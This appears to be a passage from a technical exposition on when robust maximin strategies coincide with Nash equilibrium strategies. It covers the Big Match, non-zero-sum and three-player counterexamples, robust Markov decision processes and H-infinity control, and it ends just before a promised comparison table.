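The running total alternates between 1 and 0 and never settles, so the policy has no return. Without a return it has no guarantee, and "best response" has no meaning. If a fair coin decides the sign at each step, the total still changes by 1 every time, so there's no return to take the expectation of, even though the expected reward at each step is 0.

The truncation bound from the lemma's proof rules this out when rewards are bounded, but a weaker condition can also be enough. For example, if the reward at step t is t and γ is 0.9, the rewards grow without limit, but the return is 90 because the discount γ^t shrinks faster than the rewards grow.

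Unbounded payoffs can also make the expected payoff undefined in a single round. Suppose the players name positive whole numbers m and n, and the maximiser receives 2ᵐ − 2ⁿ. Every pair of numbers gives a finite payoff, but if each player names k with probability 1/2ᵏ, the expected values of 2ᵐ and 2ⁿ are both infinite, so their difference is undefined.

*Continuity of Equilibria for Two-Person Zero-Sum Games with Noncompact Action Sets* (2016) gives conditions under which such games still have a form of value. One condition is that the maximiser has an action against which the minimiser can keep the cost below any given level only by choosing from a compact set. Conditions of this kind matter in robust control, where quadratic costs are unbounded.

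### The Big Match

Some problems have no natural discount factor, and the designer cares about the average reward over a very long time, but that average may never settle. In an example from Neyman, the reward is 1 on days 1 to 3, 0 on days 4 to 26, 1 on days 27 to 255, 0 on days 256 to 3,124, and so on in ever longer runs. The average is 0.12 after day 26, 0.91 after day 255 and 0.07 after day 3,124. Game theorists therefore often use the limit superior, the highest level to which the average keeps returning, or the limit inferior, the lowest such level.

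Either choice always gives a number, but a game can still lack an equilibrium. Gillette introduced the standard example in 1957, and Blackwell and Ferguson (1968) solved it in *The Big Match*. Every day a chooser secretly picks 0 or 1 and a predictor guesses the choice, earning 1 if correct and 0 if not. This continues until the first day the predictor guesses 1, and the predictor then earns that day's payoff every day for ever.

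The chooser can hold the predictor's long-run average to 1/2 by tossing a fair coin every day. The predictor is then right half the time while guessing 0 and has an even chance of being right when guessing 1.

The predictor can guarantee a payoff as close to 1/2 as desired, but not 1/2 itself. A predictor who never guesses 1 earns nothing from a chooser who always picks 1. Any strategy that guarantees 1/2 must therefore, after some run of 1s, guess 1 with a positive probability p. The chooser can pick 1 until the first such day, pick 0 on that day, and toss a coin every day afterwards. With probability p, the predictor wrongly guesses 1 on that day and earns 0 forever. Otherwise, the expected average is 1/2. The predictor's expected payoff is therefore (1 − p)/2, which is less than 1/2.

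In Blackwell and Ferguson's near-optimal strategies, the predictor's guesses depend on the chooser's past picks. Let k be the number of 0s so far minus the number of 1s, and fix a whole number N. The predictor guesses 1 with probability 1/(N + k + 1)². This guarantees the predictor N/(2(N + 1)), which is 0.45 for N = 9 and 0.495 for N = 99. The predictor becomes less likely to stop by guessing 1 when the chooser picks many 0s, because guessing 0 is then earning well, and more likely to do so when the chooser picks many 1s.

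A predictor whose chance of guessing 1 depends only on the day, not on the chooser's past picks, can't guarantee anything above 0. If the predictor is certain to guess 1 eventually, the chooser can pick 0 every day, which makes that guess wrong. Otherwise, the chooser can pick 0 until the remaining chance of a guess of 1 is tiny, and pick 1 from then on.

The value of the game is 1/2, because each player can guarantee it to within any ε > 0. An equilibrium would need a predictor strategy that guarantees exactly 1/2, but no such strategy exists. If the agent is the chooser and its reward is the negative of the predictor's, tossing a coin every day is robust-optimal but isn't part of any equilibrium. The game is finite and zero-sum, its rewards are bounded and both players remember everything, so it meets every assumption of the lemma except discounting. The practical loss is small, since the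 coin and the N = 99 strategy have an equilibrium gap of 0.005, and a larger N makes the gap smaller.

Discounting brings the equilibrium back. If we multiply the discounted return by 1 − γ, so that earning 1 every day is worth 1, Shapley's equation says that v is the value of this table:

| | chooser picks 0 | chooser picks 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| predictor guesses 0 | (1 − γ) + γv | γv |
| predictor guesses 1 | 0 | 1 |

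The solution is v = 1/2 for every γ below 1. The chooser tosses a coin, and the predictor guesses 1 each day with probability (1 − γ)/(2 − γ), which is about 0.0099 when γ = 0.99. As γ approaches 1, this probability shrinks to zero, and the limiting strategy of never guessing 1 guarantees only 0. The limit of optimal discounted strategies can therefore be as bad as possible for a long-run average, because that average depends entirely on the late rewards that discounting makes negligible.

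### When the discount factor is uncertain

The discounted solution can perform much worse if the designer misjudges the discount factor γ. Suppose the predictor guesses 1 with the probability optimal for γ = 0.99, but the true γ is 0.999. A chooser who always picks 0 then reduces the predictor's return from 1/2 to 1/11, because the predictor guesses 1 too soon. If the true γ is 0.9, a chooser who always picks 1 reduces the return to 1/11, because the predictor waits too long.

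Neyman asks whether one strategy can stay near-optimal when the discounting is known only roughly. He describes time preferences by weights w₁, w₂, … on successive days, which never increase and add up to 1. A discount factor γ gives day t the weight (1 − γ)γᵗ⁻¹, and an average over n days gives each of those days the weight 1/n. The distance between two sets of weights is the largest difference between them on any single day.

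Two preferences can be close by this measure and still give very different values to the same rewards. The average over 1,000 days and the average over 2,000 days differ by at most 0.0005 in the weight on any one day. But a reward of 1 on each of days 1,001 to 2,000, and 0 on all other days, is worth 0 under the first average and 0.5 under the second.

Neyman proves that in every finite zero-sum stochastic game, and for every ε > 0, there is a distance δ such that for any set of weights less than δ across, a single strategy is within ε of optimal for all weights in the set. The payoff it guarantees also varies little across the set. He can also choose the strategies so that they change gradually as the weights change. The result builds on Mertens and Neyman's 1981 theorem that, for every ε, each player in such a game has a single strategy that is within ε of optimal for all long enough averages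 and all discount factors close enough to 1.

Exactly optimal strategies can change abruptly when the weights on each day's payoff change slightly. In Neyman's example, an agent chooses once between earning 1 only today and earning 1 every day from tomorrow on. The first option is worth w₁, the weight on today's payoff, and the second is worth 1 − w₁, so the best choice switches at w₁ = 1/2. Near that point the two options are worth almost the same, so an agent that accepts a small loss can move from one to the other by gradually changing the probability of each.

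The near-optimal strategies may need memory, even though an optimal strategy for precisely known weights needs only the current state and the day. In the Big Match, a predictor who knows γ can ignore the past, but one who knows only that γ is close to 1 has to keep count of the chooser's picks. Neyman explains that earlier play may have favoured some of the possible weights, so later play has to make up for it under the others. Strategies without this memory are enough when there is only one player, when at most one player has a real choice in each state, or when the game is irreducible, meaning roughly that play keeps returning to the same set of states whatever the players do.

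## Counterexamples with a third player or payoffs that are not opposed

In the counterexamples so far, two sides had exactly opposed payoffs. When payoffs are not exactly opposed, an equilibrium strategy can have a poor worst-case payoff even in a two-by-two game where both players may randomise. Sorin (2022), in *Value and Equilibrium*, credits the following game to Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

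| | L | R |
| --- | --- | --- |
| U | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| D | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

In every cell, one of the players gains by switching, so the game has no pure equilibrium. If the row player picks U with probability p, the column player gets 1 − p from L and p from R, which are equal at p = 1/2. If the column player picks L with probability q, the row player gets 2q from U and 1 − q from D, which are equal at q = 1/3. These mixtures form the only equilibrium, in which the row player's expected payoff is 2/3 and the column player's is 1/2.

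The row player's equilibrium strategy earns 1 against L but only 1/2 against R, so it guarantees 1/2. Playing U with probability 1/3 instead earns 2/3 against either column, and no strategy guarantees more. Similarly, the column player's equilibrium strategy guarantees 1/3, while choosing each column with probability 1/2 guarantees 1/2. The guarantees of 2/3 and 1/2 equal the players' expected payoffs in equilibrium, but each player's equilibrium strategy can earn less if the other player deviates.

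In a zero-sum game, the opponent's equilibrium strategy is the most damaging reply. Here the column player could switch to R, keeping their own payoff at 1/2 but cutting the row player's from 2/3 to 1/2. The converse also fails, because no equilibrium includes the row player's robust-optimal mixture.

The row player's equilibrium probabilities depend only on the column player's payoffs. If the 2 in the table became 100, the row player would still toss a coin in equilibrium, which would still guarantee 1/2. The best guarantee would rise to 100/101, which the row player would get by playing U with probability 1/101.

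Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests when the world*, note that a player's equilibrium payoff is never less than the most they can guarantee themselves. This part of the zero-sum proof holds even when payoffs are not opposed. But it applies only when both players keep to the equilibrium, and a player whose opponent does something else can get less than that guarantee.

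### Reasons for choosing a strategy

A player can choose a strategy because it guarantees a certain payoff whatever happens, or because it's the best reply to what the player expects. Von Neumann and Morgenstern relied on the first reason. *Maximin equilibrium* (Ismail, 2014) quotes passages from their 1944 book in which they argue that a player can't describe an opponent's choices by statistical assumptions, because the opponent is reasoning too. They therefore count what a player can get "irrespective of what his opponent does", even if the opponent only wants to inflict a loss. Their argument applies whenever the opponent is hard to predict, even if the opponent isn't hostile.

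Aumann and Maschler (1972), in *Some Thoughts on the Minimax Principle*, discussed a game of this kind. According to Ismail, they didn't know what to recommend but thought the maximin strategies seemed preferable. The row player's maximin strategy is also a best response to the column player's equilibrium mixture, so it earns as much as the equilibrium strategy if the column player keeps to the equilibrium, and it protects the row player otherwise. Sorin finds no strong argument for the equilibrium strategy when the game is played once. Aumann (1985), in *On the Non-Transferable Utility Value*, wrote that "it is hard to see why the players would use their equilibrium strategies".

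The two maximin strategies don't form a Nash equilibrium. If the row player expects the column player to toss a coin, they get 1 from U but only 2/3 from the maximin mixture. If the column player expects U, they should play R. Once the players start predicting each other, worst-case payoffs are no longer enough to determine what they should do.

Aumann and Maschler also questioned the minimax recommendation for zero-sum games played in stages. The following game shows one way such a doubt can arise. Chance picks situation 1 or 2 with equal probability and tells only the row player. The column player picks l or r. In situation 1, the row player chooses between a safe option that pays 1 and a risky one that pays 3 against l and 0 against r. In situation 2, the row player has no choice and gets 0 against l and 3 against r.

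Before chance moves, planning to take the risky option guarantees 1.5 on average, because its bad outcome comes with the good outcome in situation 2. Planning to take the safe option guarantees only 0.5. But once the row player knows they are in situation 1, the risky option guarantees 0 and the safe one guarantees 1, so the safe option now has the better worst case. The equilibrium choice is still the risky option: if the column player tosses a coin, the risky option yields 1.5 on average in situation 1 and the safe one yields 1.

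In the 1960s, before Aumann and Maschler wrote, Harsanyi called a game "unprofitable" if the players' equilibrium payoffs are no better than what they can secure, and argued that rational players of such games should use maximin. In his 1964 example, a player's equilibrium strategy earns 1.5 in equilibrium but only 0.4 if the opponent makes the wrong choice, while maximin guarantees 1.5.

His general case for equilibria was that they are self-enforcing, since no player needs to trust another to keep to one. This argument is weak for mixed equilibria, because a player who is indifferent between two actions has no reason to choose them in exactly the right proportions. Harsanyi (1973), in *Games with randomly disturbed payoffs*, offered a new rationale for mixed equilibria. Suppose each player's payoffs vary slightly from one play to the next, and only that player can see the variation. Each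 player then nearly always has a single best action, and across many plays the actions come up in almost the equilibrium proportions without anyone randomising on purpose. This explains why a row player might choose U half the time, but the payoff guaranteed by doing so is still about 1/2. Hargreaves Heap and Seven mention experiments by Morgan and Sefton in which people playing unprofitable games sometimes favoured maximin and sometimes equilibrium.

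*Why you should minimax in two player zero sum games*, a post on the Alignment Forum, assumes player A believes that, whatever A plays, player B will know the resulting payoff and won't settle for a strategy that B knows is worse than another. In a zero-sum game with value v, B knows that B's own minimax strategy would hold A to at most v, so B would switch if A were getting more. A therefore expects at most v from any strategy. Since A expects at least v from A's maximin strategy, that strategy is at least as good as any other. The argument also permits any other strategy that A is sure will earn v.

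The post adds that the argument fails with more than two players or when payoffs aren't opposed, because B may then not be trying to minimise A's payoff. In the U/D game, suppose the row player picks U with probability 0.49 and, as the post assumes, the column player knows this. The column player gets 0.51 from L and 0.49 from R, so they pick L. Being predictable therefore earns the row player 0.98, far more than 2/3.

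*Zero Sum Games* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2001) gives two readings of maximin. Either the player always assumes the worst, or the player anticipates that the opponent will respond with its own best reply. Both readings lead to the same strategy in a zero-sum game, but in the U/D game the first leads to playing U with probability 1/3 and the second to playing U with probability just below 1/2. So an engineer who deploys a controller before an attacker chooses a reply needs to know what the attacker wants, unless the worst-case guarantee is enough.

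Maximin can also be much too cautious. Ismail shows this by letting each player refuse to play in a game like the one above. A player who refuses gets 0, and the other player loses 0.01 unless they refuse too. Refusing is now the only maximin strategy, since every other strategy risks a small loss. Yet a player who expects the other to follow the old equilibrium would give up 2/3 or 1/2 by refusing. Ismail instead judges a proposed pair of strategies by the worst that the opponent might do *among replies that would benefit the opponent*. In two-player zero-sum games, this gives the Nash equilibria again.

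When payoffs aren't opposed, players who use maximin can do better than players who use equilibrium strategies. Hargreaves Heap and Seven give a symmetric game with three actions in which the only pure equilibrium pays each player 5. The pure strategy with the best worst case guarantees 4, but when both players use it, each gets 6. In another of their games, two equilibria pay (4, 2) and (3, 5), and both players get 0 if they aim for different ones. If each player independently picks between the two with equal probability, they average 1.75 each, although maximin would have guaranteed each of them 2. This miscoordination can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, because any pairing of equilibrium strategies is itself an equilibrium.

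### The odd one out pays

With three players, the equivalence can fail even if the payoffs always sum to zero. Suppose each player chooses heads or tails. If one player's choice differs from the other two, that player pays 1 to each of the others. If all three choices match, nobody pays.

It is an equilibrium for all three players to play heads. Each gets 0, and a player who alone switched to tails would get −2. But heads guarantees only −2, because a player who chooses it gets −2 if the other two both play tails.

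A player who tosses a coin does better in the worst case. If the other two agree, this player matches them half the time and loses 2 the other half, averaging −1. If the other two differ, the player always matches one of them and gains 1. The coin toss therefore guarantees an average of −1. Any uneven mixture guarantees less, because the other two can both choose the side the player chooses less often.

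The even mixture is an equilibrium strategy here, since all three players tossing coins is an equilibrium. But not every equilibrium strategy in this game is robust-optimal. A player who chooses heads, as in the all-heads equilibrium, loses 2 if the other two choose tails, as in the all-tails equilibrium.

With three players, one player's gain is no longer any particular opponent's loss, even though the payoffs sum to zero. An equilibrium strategy is a best reply to the other players acting independently, while the worst case lets them coordinate. If the other two share a coin and both play whatever it shows, they hold the third player to −1. If they toss separate coins, the third player can always get at least 0, for the same reason that a team does worse without a shared coin.

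In *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games*, Cai, Candogan and colleagues study many-player games built from two-player games. Each pair of players plays its own game, each player uses the same strategy in all of their games and adds up the payoffs, and all players' total payoffs sum to zero. Linear programming finds equilibria of these games efficiently, as it does for two-player zero-sum games. But the equilibrium payoffs need not be unique, and the equilibrium strategies need not be max-min.

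Suppose the T/B game had a third player who makes no decisions but pays the column player 2 for choosing l. The column player would then always choose l, and the row player's best response would be T. T earns 1 against l but guarantees only 0, whereas the 4/5 mixture guarantees 0.4. A solver that returned this equilibrium would be correct, but the equilibrium's row strategy would have little or no robustness.

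### Where the equivalence survives

With two players, the payoffs don't have to sum to zero. In a constant-sum game they sum to the same number in every cell, as when two firms divide a fixed market. Subtracting that number from one player's payoffs makes the game zero-sum without changing either player's preferences. Multiplying one player's payoffs by a positive number doesn't change preferences either. If the column player of the T/B game receives 5 − 3u when the row player receives u, the column player still wants u to be as low as possible, and the equilibrium probabilities are still 4/5 and 2/5.

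Strictly competitive games are meant to capture this kind of opposition without reference to any scale. In such a game, if both players change their mixed strategies, either neither expected payoff changes or one rises and the other falls. Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2009), in *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games*, proved that these games are no more general than rescaled zero-sum games. Write A for the table of the row player's payoffs and −B for the column player's. The game is strictly competitive exactly when

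bᵢⱼ = λaᵢⱼ + μ for every cell,

with one positive number λ and one number μ for the whole table. Aumann and others had stated the result without a proof.

One of the two proofs goes as follows. If A has the same number in every cell, so does B, and the result is immediate. Otherwise, rescale A and B so that the entries of each run from 0 to 1. Under strict competition, the two tables have their highest and lowest entries in the same cells. Suppose the tables differ, and pick the cell where they differ most.

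The players can mix between a cell where both tables have 0 and one where both have 1 so that A's average equals its value in the chosen cell. Strict competition then requires B's average to equal B's value in that cell. So the average difference between the tables over the mixture must equal the largest difference anywhere. But the mixture gives some weight to a cell where the difference is zero, so the average difference must be smaller. This contradiction shows that the rescaled tables are identical.

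The definition has to cover mixed strategies. The textbook chapter *Strictly Competitive Games* asks only that the players rank the individual cells in opposite orders. In the chapter's example, the row player's payoffs are:

| | L | M | R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 6 | 2 | 1 |

The column player gets 7 minus the row player's payoff in every cell except the one for B and L, where they get 0 instead of 1.

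The chapter proves that any equilibrium of such a game is a pair of maximin strategies, with equilibrium and maximin both defined over the strategies that the ranking covers. The result no longer holds if the players may also mix. In the only equilibrium of this game, the row player picks T with probability 5/6, which guarantees an expected payoff of 3.5, but picking T with probability 4/5 guarantees 3.6. If the column player's payoff of 0 were 1 instead, the game would be constant-sum, and the equilibrium probability would also be 4/5.

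### An adversary with private costs

An attacker may have to spend resources on an attack, or may gain from something other than the damage. Either adds a term to the attacker's payoff, and whether the equivalence still holds depends on which variables determine that term.

Suppose the column player of the T/B game gets a bonus of 5 whenever the row player picks T. The column player's own action doesn't affect the bonus, so their best responses and the game's equilibria stay the same. The row player's 4/5 mixture therefore remains both robust-optimal and an equilibrium strategy. The modified game isn't strictly competitive, so strict competition is sufficient for the equivalence but not necessary.

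Suppose instead that playing r reduces the column player's payoff by k. The row player's payoffs, and therefore their guarantees, don't change. But the column player is now indifferent only when the row player picks T with probability (4 + k)/5.

| Cost of r | Row player's equilibrium probability of T | Row player's equilibrium payoff | Guarantee of that strategy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
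| 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The row player relies on the cost to discourage r, so it plays T more often than is safe. The equilibrium payoff does not reflect this risk and stays at 0.4 while the guarantee falls. When the cost is high enough to rule out r, the equilibrium payoff rises to 1 and the guarantee falls to 0.

If the adversary's private costs are small, the agent's equilibrium strategy still guarantees almost the value v of the original zero-sum game. Let k now be the difference between the adversary's highest and lowest private costs. The agent's equilibrium payoff is at least v, because the agent can reply to any adversary strategy with one that earns at least v. No switch by the adversary can lower this payoff by more than k, because the adversary would then gain more than any added cost and would have a reason to leave the equilibrium.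 The equilibrium strategy therefore guarantees at least v − k.

We can also say exactly which payoff the equilibrium strategy protects. Adding to a player's payoff a term that depends only on the opponent's action leaves that player's best responses unchanged, and so leaves the equilibria unchanged. Hargreaves Heap and Seven use this fact to build games with the same equilibria but different maximin strategies. If we add the column player's cost to the *row* player's payoff, the game becomes zero-sum again:

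| | l | r |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T | 1 | 0 + k |
| B | −2 | 2 + k |

For k = 0.5, the robust-optimal strategy in this table plays T with probability 0.9 and guarantees 0.7. It is the earlier equilibrium strategy, but this table adds the adversary's penalty to the row player's payoff. Without that addition, the strategy guarantees the row player 0.2. An engineer who solves a game with such a penalty should therefore recompute the worst case without the penalty before quoting a guarantee.

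The lemma of Kaplowitz and colleagues covers only zero-sum SA-MDPs, and the same calculation shows why it needs that condition. In the dial game, the agent guarantees itself 1/2 by tossing a coin to choose between the reported position and the one before it. If a false report lowers the adversary's payoff by 0.2, in equilibrium the agent believes the report with probability 0.6. The agent still earns 1/2 in equilibrium, but an adversary that ignores this penalty can reduce that to 0.4 by always lying.

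The agent that tosses a fair coin gets 1/2 whatever the adversary's payoffs are, and would get the same if the reports came from a faulty sensor. The engineer can find this strategy knowing only the agent's own payoffs and which false reports are possible. But the agent still gets only 1/2 when the adversary has no reason to lie. If the adversary's penalty for a false report were more than 1, every report would be true, and an agent that believed them all would always be right.

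## Robust control as a game against the model

An engineer can treat robust control as a zero-sum game between the agent and an imaginary opponent, usually called nature. The ambiguity set contains the models of the environment that the agent needs protection against, such as models with a faulty sensor, a worn tyre or a different mass from the one estimated. Nature picks the model in this set that does the agent the most harm. Its payoff is defined as the negative of the agent's return, so unlike a real attacker, nature has no private incentives that could stop the game from being zero-sum.

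To define the game, the engineer has to specify not only the ambiguity set but also what nature observes, when it moves and whether it can change the model during play. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) starts from a version in which the agent's policy can react to everything that happens, while nature picks one model that never changes.

### Two candidate models

Suppose the columns of the T/B game are two models of a machine and the rows are two settings. T earns 1 if model l is true and 0 if model r is true, while B earns −2 if l is true and 2 if r is true. Choosing T for certain guarantees a payoff of at least 0, and choosing it with probability 4/5 guarantees an expected payoff of 0.4.

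The gain from randomising depends on when nature moves. If the true model is fixed before the coin lands, as the stiffness of a part would be, nature's choice can depend on the probabilities 4/5 and 1/5 but not on the result. If instead the machine behaves differently under the load that each setting creates, nature moves after the coin lands, like a column player who sees the row first. The best guarantee is then 0, with or without randomising.

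Although a machine has only one true model, letting nature randomise too doesn't change the agent's choice. Nature's mixing can't lower any policy's guarantee, so the 4/5 mixture stays robust-optimal. But this mixture is part of a Nash equilibrium only if nature can pick l with probability 2/5.

We can read nature's mixture as a belief. An engineer who gave model l a probability of 2/5 would expect 0.4 from T, from B and from any mixture of them, and under any other belief the best available policy would have a higher expected payoff. Statisticians call this belief the least favourable prior. An engineer would have to hold it for the robust policy to be a best response, and can judge whether it is plausible.

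### A fixed model and a changing one

In an example from Grand-Clément, a process starts in s₀ and moves to either a good state with reward 1 or a bad state with reward 0. It then returns to s₀ and repeats. Action a₁ leads to the good state with probability p, and a₂ leads there with probability 1 − p. The ambiguity set contains two models, p = 0 and p = 1. With γ = 0.9, an agent that always reached the good state would get a total discounted reward of 4.74.

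An agent without memory does best by tossing a coin on every visit to s₀, which guarantees 2.37. An agent with memory tosses a coin only on the first visit, because it learns the right action from where it ends up. This guarantees 4.29, since the agent can go wrong only on that visit.

This advantage disappears if nature can choose p again on each visit. Nature can then hold every policy to 2.37 by tossing its own coin each time. It can do the same with a model that never changes if the ambiguity set contains all values of p from 0 to 1, because at p = 1/2 both actions are equally good and there is nothing to learn. If nature can choose p after seeing the action, the process always goes to the bad state.

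| Nature's choice | Best guarantee without memory | Best guarantee with memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| p = 0 or p = 1, once | 2.37 | 4.29 |
| Any p from 0 to 1, once | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| p = 0 or p = 1, on each visit | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| p = 0 or p = 1, on each visit, after seeing the action | 0 | 0 |

Tossing one coin before play to choose between the two models is different from setting p = 1/2. In both cases, a₁ has an even chance of being right on the first visit. But the single coin fixes the model for the rest of the game, and the agent can discover which one it is.

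### The robust Bellman equation

A robust Markov decision process is a Markov decision process with an ambiguity set for its transition probabilities. The idea dates from the 1970s. Iyengar and, separately, Nilim and El Ghaoui published the theory of the discounted case in 2005, and Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem extended it in 2013. The theory is simplest when nature can choose the probabilities for each state and action without limiting its choices for any other. Such an ambiguity set is called (s,a)-rectangular. The best guarantee v(s) from each state then satisfies the robust Bellman equation

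v(s) = the maximum over a, of the minimum over p in P(s, a), of Σₛ′ p(s′)[R(s, a) + γv(s′)],

where P(s, a) is the set of transition probabilities that nature may use after action a in state s.

Suppose a machine can run fast or slowly until it breaks, after which it earns nothing. Running fast earns 2 per step, and the machine survives each step with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. Running slowly earns 1, and the probability is between 0.9 and 0.95. With γ = 0.9, the equation for a working machine is

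v = max(2 + 0.9 × 0.6v, 1 + 0.9 × 0.9v).

Running slowly guarantees 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26, and running fast guarantees 2/(1 − 0.54) = 4.35, so the robust-optimal policy is to run slowly. At the midpoints of the two ranges, running fast would earn 6.15 and running slowly 5.97, so an engineer who trusted the midpoints would run the machine fast.

In an s-rectangular set, nature's choices in different states are still independent, but its choices for different actions in the same state may be linked. The good-and-bad example is of this kind because one number p governs both actions in s₀. The agent may now need to randomise, and the equation becomes a small zero-sum game in each state, as in Shapley's stochastic games:

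v(s) = the maximum over π, of the minimum over P in P(s), of Σₐ π(a) Σₛ′ P(s′ | a)[R(s, a) + γv(s′)].

Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, restates that for (s,a)-rectangular sets, some deterministic policy that uses only the current state is robust-optimal, while for s-rectangular sets that are convex in each state, the agent still needs only the current state but may have to randomise. The T/B game explains the difference. Under (s,a)-rectangularity, nature can choose a separate response to each action, which helps it as much as seeing the action first would.

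Grand-Clément proves that max-min equals min-max when the ambiguity set is s-rectangular, convex and compact. The proof applies the minimax theorem in each state separately. Once the values of the next states are fixed, the expected return from a state is linear in the policy π and linear in the transition probabilities P. The theorem doesn't apply directly to the return over the whole game, which isn't linear in either player's choice because the same transition probabilities act repeatedly during play. Neither player's choice in one state restricts the choice in another, so the solutions for each state combine into one policy and one model.

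He also proves that the equivalence then holds for robust decision processes, with nature's model as the minimiser's strategy. A best response to nature's equilibrium model may still not be robust. In the good-and-bad example, if p can be anything from 0 to 1, the equilibrium model is p = 1/2. Always playing a₁ is optimal in that model but guarantees only 0.

### One unknown in many places

A rectangular set lets nature choose the worst case in every state at once. In practice, a single unknown such as a robot's mass or a road's friction often affects many states. Grand-Clément gives a one-step example that starts in either of two states with equal probability, where one number p between 0 and 1 affects both. In the first state, the agent's best action earns 1 − p on average. In the second, the agent can choose either a payoff of 0 or a gamble that earns 2p − 1 on average.

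The gamble works as insurance, because it pays well exactly when the first state pays badly. An agent that takes it half the time earns

½(1 − p) + ½ × ½(2p − 1) = 0.25

whatever p is. If nature could choose p separately in each state, the best guarantee would be 0. The policy also depends on the initial distribution, because an agent that knew it would start in the second state would refuse the gamble.

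A shared unknown can make memory useful even when the ambiguity set is convex. Suppose a light comes on with probability p. If it does, the agent gets a bonus of 2 with probability 1 − p. Next, whether or not the light came on, the agent picks left, which earns 1 with probability p, or right, which earns 1 with probability 1 − p. An agent that picks left after seeing the light and right otherwise earns

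2p(1 − p) + p² + (1 − p)² = 1

for every p. An agent that has forgotten the light can guarantee only 1/2, since nature can choose p = 0 or p = 1, whichever makes the agent's more likely pick wrong. With a separate p at each stage, nature could keep the light off and set the last p to 1/2, and remembering the light would be worthless.

Coupling also makes worst cases hard to compute. Grand-Clément adapts a proof by Goh and colleagues that evaluating even a fixed policy can be NP-hard. Imagine a traveller who moves at random between n towns along one-way roads and earns 1 on every visit to the home town. Nature sets the probabilities, subject to the condition that the probabilities of entering each town add up to 1, as do those of leaving it. This condition links all the towns and means that the average time between visits home is at most n steps. Variation in that time only raises the discounted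 return, so nature would like the traveller to come home exactly every n steps, which would give

1/(1 − γⁿ).

Nature can push the return this low only if some route visits every town once and ends where it started. Deciding whether a map has such a route is NP-hard.

### Robust decision processes as stochastic games

Several recent papers make the imaginary opponent, nature, a player in a stochastic game. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (Latha, Žikelić and colleagues, 2026) assumes that nature sees the agent's action before choosing the transition probabilities and may choose new ones at every step. The paper studies (s,a)-rectangular sets in which each P(s, a) is a polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners. Each step of the robust process becomes two moves in a turn-based game. The agent picks an action, nature picks a corner of P(s, a), and chance draws the next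 state from the probabilities at that corner.

Nature needs only the corners because the expected value of the next state is linear in the probabilities, and a linear function on a polytope reaches its minimum at a corner. In the machine example, nature can then choose either 0.6 or 0.9 after "fast", instead of any number from 0.6 to 0.9. *Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs* (2026) calls this construction the vertex game and uses it for goals that depend on the whole course of play, such as visiting a certain state infinitely often.

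Latha and colleagues also convert any such game back into a robust decision process. Both conversions preserve the probability distribution of the return, apart from a constant factor, so they also work for an agent that cares about risk as well as the average return. Solving these robust processes is therefore as hard as solving simple stochastic games. Whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists for those games is a long-standing open question. If the agent has only partial observations, no algorithm can always decide whether the agent can guarantee more than a given expected discounted return, but algorithms can approximate the best guarantee as closely as required.

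The conversion assumes a list of corners, but engineers usually describe a polytope by inequalities, and the list can be far longer. A cube in 20 dimensions has 40 faces and about a million corners. Pérez works directly from the inequalities. For (s,a)-rectangular sets, he shows that policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, takes polynomial time if the discount factor is fixed. If the discount factor is part of the input, a polynomial-time method would also solve parity games in polynomial time, and whether that is possible is another open question. For s-rectangular sets, he proves only that polynomial memory is enough.

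Researchers now use methods from each field in the other. *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs* (2026) shows how to write a turn-based game as a robust process in which the ambiguity set limits the largest error in any single probability. *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) extends its analysis of robust processes to turn-based games. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that for a large class of robust processes, nature does no better by changing the model during play than by fixing it. For these processes, an engineer can solve the game with a changing model and lose nothing in the worst case if the true model is constant. The first row of the table above is outside this class.

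### A push at every step

When the system is continuous, control engineers often represent model error as a disturbance. Let x be a vehicle's distance from the centre of its lane, u the controller's correction and w a push by nature:

x′ = x + u + w.

The controller's cost at each step is x² + u² − g²w². The first two terms penalise the controller for distance and effort, and the third penalises nature for disturbing the system. Because this is a cost, the controller now minimises it and nature maximises it. This is a one-dimensional case of H-infinity control, which limits how much a system can amplify disturbances.

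Suppose the value of the game from x is Px² for some number P. Then

Px² = min over u, max over w, of [x² + u² − g²w² + P(x + u + w)²].

We can solve this one player at a time.

- Nature maximises P(x + u + w)² − g²w². If P is below g², this has a peak at w = P(x + u)/(g² − P), where it equals M(x + u)² with M = Pg²/(g² − P). If P is above g², bigger pushes always pay and the cost has no limit.
- The controller minimises u² + M(x + u)². The solution is u = −Mx/(1 + M), at a cost of Mx²/(1 + M).

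Adding the x² from the current step gives P = 1 + M/(1 + M), so the feedback gain, the fraction of x that the controller corrects at each step, is P − 1. Substituting for M gives

P² − P = g²/(g² − 1).

For g² = 4, the positive solution is P = 1.758, and the gain is 0.758. Without disturbances, the equation is P² − P = 1, and the gain is 0.618. The controller corrects more strongly in the first case because nature's equilibrium disturbance, 0.19x, pushes the state outwards.

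The condition P < g² holds exactly when g² is above 2. At g² = 2, P also equals 2, and when g² is below 2 no controller of this kind has a finite guarantee. The finite minimax theorem doesn't cover this game, because costs are unbounded, the players choose from all real numbers and there is no discounting. Instead, the equation for P, a Riccati equation, and the condition P < g² establish that the game has a value. Neither player has to randomise, because the cost curves upwards in u and downwards in w, which gives a saddle point in pure strategies.

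The order of moves still matters. If the controller could see each push before responding, the equation for P would be the same, but nature's problem would have a maximum whenever P/(1 + P) is below g². The game would then have a value for every g² above 1.

Adding up the steps turns the value into a guarantee against any sequence of pushes:

Σ(x² + u²) ≤ 1.758x₀² + 4Σw².

The following table compares three gains when the system starts at x₀ = 1. The last column gives the value g² must exceed for the controller to have a finite guarantee.

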